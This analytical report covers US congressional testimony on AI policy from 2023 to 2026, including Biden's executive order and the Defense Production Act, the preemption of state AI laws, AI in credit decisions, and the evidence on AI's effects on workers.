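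Her caution was justified for the places that mattered most. If the model wrongly confirmed that a building had good service, officials might not check it, and the area could lose money it needed. People with poor internet access may also be less likely to file a correction online, so a lack of complaints wouldn't prove the map was right. Lang's idea would be safer if officials used the model only to choose which buildings to inspect first and still checked a random sample of the rest.

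### The dispute over the 2023 AI executive order

Biden signed the AI executive order on October 30, 2023. Most of it directed federal agencies to produce reports, guidance and plans. But Section 4.2 required companies developing, or intending to develop, the most powerful AI models to report regularly to the Commerce Department, including the results of safety tests. The main threshold was training with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, a think tank that promotes new technology, believed that no model had reached it when Biden signed the order.

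Biden based this duty on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets presidents direct industry to supply what national defense needs. The March 21, 2024, hearing, where Turner Lee faced three critics of the order, focused mainly on whether the law allowed it. Thierer said that Biden had turned a law for encouraging production "on its head". According to the House Oversight Committee hearing record, Chilson argued that the act did not apply because the country faced no shortage of AI, reporting would not produce more of it, and a president could not use the act to get ahead of Congress, which was considering 28 AI bills.

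Jennifer Huddleston of the libertarian Cato Institute was more concerned about the separation of powers in *Statement of Jennifer Huddleston* (2024). She warned that Congress struggles to recover authority once a president has claimed it, and that a later president might use that authority for other ends. She also wrote that developers would have to submit to government-run "red teaming", in which testers try to make a system misbehave. She overstated the requirement, because Section 4.2 required companies to report the results of such tests, not to let the government run them.

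The critics' legal case also had a gap. Asked whether any government had used the act to extract information from companies, Thierer and Chilson said they knew of no earlier example. But the act includes a power to collect information, which the Commerce Department has long used for mandatory surveys of industries important to defense. Nobody at the hearing discussed the harder question of whether that power extended to continuous reports on commercial AI models.

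Turner Lee called the order "preparation" rather than overreach. Her written testimony, *How the White House Executive Order on AI ensures an effective governance regime* (Turner Lee, 2024), presented it as part of a longer process. The order followed the White House's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights in 2022, a federal framework for managing AI risks in January 2023, and safety commitments from seven AI companies that July. Beside the online version of the testimony, Brookings disclosed that three of those companies, Google, Meta and Microsoft, were its donors.

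This history was a better defense of the order's content than of its legal basis. The earlier measures were all voluntary, while companies that ignored a duty under the Defense Production Act could face criminal penalties. When Representative William Timmons, a Republican, asked who might go to jail, Turner Lee agreed that enforcement needed clarification. She said Biden had invoked the act because Congress had not legislated. Congress's inaction explains why he might have wanted the power, but it doesn't establish that the act gave it to him. She made a stronger point when she reminded the subcommittee that most of the order, including its sections on the workforce and on how agencies use AI, did not depend on the act.

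The witnesses also disagreed about innovation. Chilson said companies might keep their models below the threshold to avoid reporting. Turner Lee expected clearer rules to give companies more certainty and help them innovate. Neither offered data on what reporting would cost. The subcommittee's chair, Nancy Mace, raised a security concern, citing a warning from another Brookings fellow, John Villasenor, that the government's collection of company information could become a "target list" for foreign hackers. But Turner Lee trusted the Commerce Department to protect the information.

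Turner Lee asked Congress to replace the order with laws, and named two bipartisan proposals, the National AI Commission Act and a bill against deceptive AI in elections. More than two years later, Baird (2026), in *A Congressional Commission on AI Risk is Overdue*, also urged Congress to set up a bipartisan commission to work out the government's role, as it did after the September 11 attacks.

Both parties used the hearing selectively. The House Committee on Oversight and Accountability's *Hearing Wrap Up* (2024), which the Republican majority published the same day, quotes the other three witnesses but omits Turner Lee. It includes Mace's question about whether the Commerce Department could keep companies' secrets safe and the three critics' answers, but not Turner Lee's "yes". The panel was also less representative than it looked. Gerald Connolly, the subcommittee's senior Democrat, quoted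 witnesses Republicans had invited to an earlier hearing who had praised the order.

Representative Ayanna Pressley, a Democrat, did the reverse. Her office's *Pressley Calls for Congress to Address Risks of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) consists mostly of her exchange with Turner Lee, the only witness she questioned. Pressley asked whether the order did enough about biased AI. Turner Lee answered "I wholeheartedly agree", but then recommended that Congress add a privacy law and limits on facial recognition, which suggests she thought the order was not enough. Pressley had called the charge of overreach "absurd" before asking her first question. The exchange gave her expert support for her position, but there is no sign that it changed her mind.

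Thierer and Turner Lee agreed that the order might not last. He noted that another president could change it "with the stroke of a pen", and she had warned the Energy and Commerce subcommittee in 2023 that the next president might reverse it. President Trump rescinded it on January 20, 2025, his first day back in office, before any court had settled whether the reporting duty was lawful. Huddleston had feared that the executive branch would hold on to the power, but in this case it did not.

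Trump signed his own AI safety order in June 2026. Some of its tasks resemble those in Biden's, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. NHPR's *Trump signs AI safety order seeking voluntary review of new models* (2026) explained that the order asks companies to let the government test their most powerful models up to 30 days before release, though they are free to refuse. This would give officials access to the models themselves, whereas Biden's order required only information about them.

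## 2025–2026: State AI laws, AI in finance and help for workers

Republicans controlled both houses of Congress in 2025 and 2026, so they chose the hearing subjects and most of the witnesses. In July 2025 the Trump administration published its AI Action Plan, which aimed to speed up the development and use of AI. Turner Lee criticized parts of the plan at two House hearings that September. In March 2026 Muro proposed ways for the government to help more regions and workers benefit from AI.

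### A ten-year pause on state AI laws

With no general federal law on AI, the states had begun writing their own. In her written testimony for the September 17 hearing, Turner Lee (2025) reported that all 50 states had introduced AI legislation that year and 38 had enacted more than 100 measures in total. She called states "laboratories of democracy" and wanted Congress to let them keep experimenting, especially while the administration was weakening the federal agencies that protect consumers.

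Two of Turner Lee's examples were settlements. Massachusetts obtained $2.5 million from a student loan company accused of doing too little to keep its automated lending model from harming Black, Hispanic and noncitizen applicants. Texas reached a settlement over deceptive claims about medical AI. She described the Texas case as holding hospitals accountable, but the settlement was with the software's developer, Pieces Technologies. Both states relied on laws that cover many products besides AI. The cases show why states should be free to enforce their laws, but a pause limited to AI-specific laws might not have stopped either one.

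At the federal level, Turner Lee asked for human oversight of automated decisions, disclosure to the people affected, and independent audits. One county's child welfare software disproportionately flagged Black families for mandatory neglect investigations, and social workers disagreed with its risk ratings a third of the time. Human reviewers can therefore catch mistakes, but she warned of automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine too much. An auditor could look across thousands of cases for patterns that a single social worker would never see. She did not say who would carry out the audits, how often, or what would happen to a company that failed one.

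Kinsey Fabrizio, president of the Consumer Technology Association, a trade group with over 1,200 member companies, asked Congress to pause enforcement of state and local AI laws for ten years while it wrote a single federal framework. According to the House Oversight Committee hearing record, she said legislators had introduced more than 1,000 AI bills in 2025, many of them conflicting. She argued that the patchwork gives large companies an advantage because small ones can't afford the lawyers to keep up.

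The number of bills overstates the burden, because companies have to obey only those that pass, about a tenth by Turner Lee's count. Fabrizio's point about small companies is stronger, since even 100 laws are a lot for a startup to follow. But the pause she proposed would suspend state protections immediately, and the federal framework might never arrive. When Eric Burlison, a Republican, asked which rules she wanted in the framework, she offered to get back to him.

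Samuel Hammond of the Foundation for American Innovation took no position on state laws. He wanted the government to monitor the most advanced AI in real time, keep advanced chips from China, support research on controlling AI, and consider new forms of government. AI agents could then complete software tasks that took people about two hours and 17 minutes. He expected them to manage a full workday's task within 8 to 14 months if the trend continued, and that forecast held up well. Turner Lee was more doubtful about artificial general intelligence, citing a survey in which over three quarters of AI researchers thought current methods unlikely to produce it. She used this doubt to argue for dealing with present harms first, but her case doesn't depend on it, because rapid progress makes rules on automated decisions more urgent.

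Nancy Mace, the chair, sided with Fabrizio and called AI a federal issue because the business crosses state lines. Turner Lee brought up the states again when answering a question about China, saying that attorneys general were trying to "keep our grandmothers safe from AI". Mace replied that scams already existed. Shontel Brown, the senior Democrat, asked Turner Lee about inequality, job training and guardrails, and then called for federal legislation to prevent bias. No member asked about independent audits.

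Turner Lee found more agreement on privacy. Burlison, tired of daily calls from strangers wanting to buy his rental homes, suggested extending the protection that medical records have to other personal data. Turner Lee and Fabrizio both supported a federal privacy law. In 2023 Turner Lee had complained that differing state privacy laws left companies uncertain and people unequally protected, a complaint similar to Fabrizio's about AI laws. She told Mace that a national policy limiting the states would be "too premature", which is consistent with her 2023 complaint if state laws fill the gap until Congress acts.

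### The preemption dispute after the Senate vote

The Senate had already rejected a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws, voting 99–1 on July 1, 2025, to remove it from a budget bill. Turner Lee took the vote as a sign of support for state regulation. It is better evidence of opposition to that particular moratorium, because Republican leaders soon tried again to preempt state laws, or override them with federal law. In November, House leaders considered adding preemption to the annual defense bill (Alvarez, *Moratoriums and Federal Preemption of State Artificial Intelligence Laws Pose Serious Risks*, 2025). On December 2, Majority Leader Steve Scalise conceded that the defense bill "wasn't the best place" but said House leaders were looking for another, according to Bloomberg Government's *Tech Industry Drive to Block State AI Laws Hits Wall in Congress* (2025).

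Later that month Trump signed an executive order directing federal agencies to challenge state AI laws, since a president can't repeal them, according to MultiState's *White House Campaign Against State AI Legislation Gains Momentum in 2026*. The order also directed two presidential advisers to work with Congress on a law to preempt state AI laws. DC Journal's *AI regulatory governance in 2026* lists the state laws that this proposed law would spare, including those on child safety and on states' own purchases of AI.

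In March 2026 the White House sent Congress a legislative framework. It called on Congress to preempt state laws on developers' liability and not to create a new federal rulemaking agency, according to Bloomberg Government's *Trump AI Framework Would Preempt State Laws* (2026). Wheeler had wanted such an agency.

On June 4, Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a narrower proposal, a 269-page draft that would preempt state laws on AI development for three years (GovTech, *Proposed Federal AI Bill Would Pre-empt States for 3 Years*, 2026). It might leave states free to regulate how lenders and employers use AI, which was Turner Lee's main concern.

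On July 23 Obernolte introduced the FRONTIER Act, a stand-alone bill drawn from the draft, and Trahan was among the cosponsors. It would set national standards for developers of the most advanced AI, including independent audits, incident reports and assessments of catastrophic risk, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). Turner Lee had also asked for independent audits, but she wanted them to cover automated decisions about ordinary people. An audit of a large developer's safety precautions would not show whether a bank's model treats borrowers fairly.

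The November 2026 elections determine which party will chair each chamber's committees from January 2027 and therefore invite most of the witnesses. Democrats share more of Turner Lee's concerns and could invite her as a majority witness in any chamber they control. In a chamber with a Republican majority, she would probably remain a minority witness. Bills that Congress doesn't enact by early January lapse, so the preemption dispute will pass to whichever party has the majority.

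### What Turner Lee changed on AI in finance

The day after the Oversight hearing, Turner Lee testified to the House Financial Services subcommittee on digital assets, financial technology and AI. Turner Lee (2025) wrote that almost 50 million US adults have too little credit history for common scoring models. Black consumers are twice as likely as white consumers to have no score or a subprime one, and Hispanic consumers are 1.5 times as likely.

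Lenders can use other data to assess these people, which could help some of them get a first loan. But some of that data may act as a proxy for race or wealth, which could give lenders another way to discriminate. Her examples included an applicant's type of device, their email provider, and whether they capitalized the first letters of their name.

She recommended enforcing existing law, requiring disclosure, encouraging responsible development, preparing for AI agents, and teaching people about AI in finance. These recommendations differ from the ones she gave the same committee's task force in 2019 as follows.

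| Subject | 2019 | September 18, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Civil rights and lending laws | Modernize them for the internet | Dropped the request to modernize them; added money and independence for the agencies that enforce them |
| Checks for bias | A bias impact statement and regular audits, with a possible "gold seal" | Kept audits; dropped the statement and seal; added fairness checks before a model goes into use |
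| Human involvement | More people involved in credit decisions | Kept, with expert supervision of AI agents |
| Sandboxes and safe harbors | Supported both | Kept both, but wanted disclosure and continuous monitoring in sandboxes |
| Diverse technology staff | Hire and keep more | Dropped here, though she had called for diverse talent the day before |
| Disclosure to consumers | Not among her recommendations | Added as a legal requirement, even when a person makes the final decision |
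| AI literacy | Not among her recommendations | Added, along with better access to broadband |

The largest change is that Turner Lee relied less on companies to regulate themselves and wanted Congress to make disclosure mandatory, as she had already suggested in 2023. She had also become warier of regulatory sandboxes. Senator Ted Cruz had just proposed letting AI companies apply for waivers from regulations, and she objected that this could let favored companies avoid accountability. She cited the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's (CFPB) conclusion that its own experiments had entrenched a single company's advantages.

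She thought existing law already covered much of the problem. Lenders must give specific and accurate reasons for denying credit, and in 2023 the CFPB told them that this applied even when they used complex models. The Trump administration revoked that guidance and cut the agency back. The statutes remain in force, so borrowers still have a legal right to those reasons, though they have lost much of the enforcement. Disclosure also has limits, because a borrower who learns that her email provider lowered her score may still have been treated unfairly.

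Merrill, the lending software executive, had likewise thought in 2019 that regulators already had enough power. They may find it harder to handle the newer risk from AI agents, systems that carry out complex tasks with little direction. Rinehart (2026), a fellow at the American Enterprise Institute, warned the Senate Banking Committee about these agents in June in *The Evidence on Generative AI and the American Economy*. If large banks used agents built on the same model, the agents might all react to market news in the same way and make prices swing more. They might also exploit gaps in the rules faster than regulators could close them. Rinehart recommended scenario planning and better data, not a new financial law. Turner Lee's disclosures would do little about this risk because it threatens the whole market and doesn't come from a decision about any one customer.

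### Muro's platform for AI adoption

Muro testified on March 3, 2026, at a hearing on the practical benefits of AI. Muro (2026) proposed a national "AI-adoption platform", by which he meant a set of federal policies in five areas:

- research, with much more federal money over the next decade and wider access to computing power and data;
- regional clusters, with new centers devoted to AI under two existing grant programs, the Commerce Department's technology hubs and the National Science Foundation's innovation engines;
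- talent, with visa reform to keep leading researchers and AI education for the whole workforce;
- infrastructure, with faster permits for power and data centers;
- worker security, with retraining, wage insurance, health care not tied to one employer, and temporary income support.

The research and regional money would mostly help universities and companies outside the places that already dominate AI. The San Francisco Bay Area and a group of other leading hubs receive about 60 percent of research funding. Muro suggested that a community could offer a data center developer quicker approval in return for shared computing power, research partnerships and training. Residents would then still benefit after the construction jobs end, but a small town may have little bargaining power if the developer can build elsewhere.

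Muro's most developed idea for helping workers was a "Universal Basic Adjustment Benefit", which he and a colleague had described in 2017. It would pay displaced workers a temporary income while they trained for other work. Korinek's seed basic income, by contrast, would go to everyone, employed or not. Muro did not tell senators how much his benefit would pay, how long it would last or what it would cost, and he acknowledged that much remained to be worked out.

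He wanted to revive the national AI research institutes and pointed out that Trump's first administration had launched them. He also quoted Vice President JD Vance's promise of higher wages. Republican senators could therefore support parts of the plan as a continuation of their party's policies.

He argued for more federal spending on AI research by comparing it with the $32 billion that a national commission had advised reaching by 2026. Federal spending rose from $2.98 billion in 2024 to $3.32 billion in 2025, about a tenth of that target. US companies invested $109.1 billion in AI in 2024, against $9.3 billion in China, but he said private money would not replace basic research at universities.

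Muro also cited a forecast that China's spending on generative AI would grow 86 percent a year from 2022 to 2027 and could reach a third of world AI investment. This is hard to reconcile with his other figures. If all of China's $9.3 billion grew at that rate for three years, it would reach about $60 billion, little more than half of what US companies invested in 2024. The two sets of figures may cover different kinds of spending, but the forecast is weak evidence that China is about to catch up.

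### Pro-worker AI

Muro wanted some federal research grants to support "pro-worker AI". Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson (2026) define this in *Building pro-worker artificial intelligence* as AI that makes human skills more valuable by expanding what workers can do. They wrote the paper for the Hamilton Project, an economic policy program at Brookings. Muro cited the paper for this idea and for people's fears of automation, but used none of its numbers.

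The paper illustrates the definition with aircraft mechanics, who numbered 161,000 in the United States in 2024 and had median pay of $79,000. One imaginary tool guides "any kid with a screwdriver" through a repair, so an airline no longer needs trained mechanics. Another suggests tests and procedures to a trained mechanic, whose training stays valuable because using the tool takes experience.

Acemoglu and his co-authors divide new technology into five categories. They consider only one, technology that creates new tasks for people, unambiguously good for workers. They expect companies to invest too little in such technology because automation looks more profitable. They propose nine policy directions, including changes to the tax code, stronger competition and protection for workers' expertise.

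They also cite a 2024 survey in which 52 percent of US workers were worried about AI's effect on their jobs. Among workers who used AI, 42 percent expected it to reduce their future opportunities, compared with 30 percent of those who didn't. The users may be more pessimistic because they work in the occupations where AI is most capable.

The economist Joshua Gans, in *WTF is pro worker AI*, doubted that anyone could tell from the paper what the term means. This would be a practical problem for an agency awarding Muro's grants. Rinehart described a study of 5,179 customer support agents in which an AI assistant raised productivity by 14 percent on average and by about 34 percent for novices, but hardly helped experienced staff. The assistant may therefore have made experience less valuable. Acemoglu and his co-authors put technology that levels expertise in this way in a separate category,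 which they don't count as clearly pro-worker.

### What the evidence on jobs supports

Muro cited a Brookings estimate that 30 percent of workers could see generative AI disrupt at least half of their tasks. The estimate measures exposure and does not predict that 30 percent will lose their jobs. Palagashvili, a labor economist at the Mercatus Center, told a Senate subcommittee in July 2026 that automating some of a job's tasks doesn't necessarily eliminate the job (*AI and the American Workforce*, 2026). Palagashvili also reported that over 95 percent of companies using AI had seen no change in total employment. About 44 percent used it to assist workers and 10 percent to replace tasks.

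Rinehart reached a similar conclusion. He cited surveys of 25,000 Danish workers, linked to employment records, which found that AI had no measurable effect on pay or employment in any of 11 occupations. But the surveys date from 2023 and 2024, before AI agents could do a day's work. He also cited a study of more than 12,000 companies in Europe and the United States, which found that adopting AI raised labor productivity by 4 percent without reducing staff. The gains were larger at companies that spent more on training, which supports Muro's emphasis on it. Very small companies saw no significant gain.

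The most worrying evidence comes from a Stanford study that both witnesses discussed. It found that employment of workers aged 22 to 25 in the most exposed occupations fell by 6 percent from late 2022 to July 2025, while employment of older workers in those occupations rose by 6 to 9 percent. AI may not be the main cause. Palagashvili noted that job postings in these occupations peaked in spring 2022, months before ChatGPT appeared, and Rinehart cited a Yale Budget Lab analysis that found no strong evidence of an effect so far.

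If AI is making it harder to get a first job, Muro's adjustment benefit would miss many of those affected, because it is for displaced workers and not for graduates who have yet to find work. Retraining may not help these graduates much either. At the September 2025 hearing, Hammond told Suhas Subramanyam, a Democrat, that federal retraining programs tended not to work very well, and recommended training on the job. Subramanyam then said that information technology graduates in his district already had strong skills but could not find work.

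Muro's proposal for health care not tied to one employer has firmer support. Palagashvili found that solo self-employment rose 20 percent between 2022–2023 and 2025 in the ten occupations most exposed to AI, and barely changed in the ten least exposed. She cautioned that the figures don't prove AI was the cause, but self-employed people don't get benefits from an employer in any case. Ten states had adopted voluntary frameworks for portable benefits by July 2026, and Palagashvili urged Congress to give companies similar legal protection when they contribute to independent workers' accounts.

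She also asked for better data. When the Census Bureau broadened its question about AI in November 2025, the share of businesses reporting AI use rose from 10 to 17 percent, although businesses had not suddenly changed what they were doing. The bipartisan AI Workforce PREPARE Act would add questions about AI to federal surveys of workers and businesses. Palagashvili described it as a bill about measurement, which was not one of Muro's five areas. Better measurement could help Congress decide who needs his adjustment benefit, but the bill would not fund that benefit.
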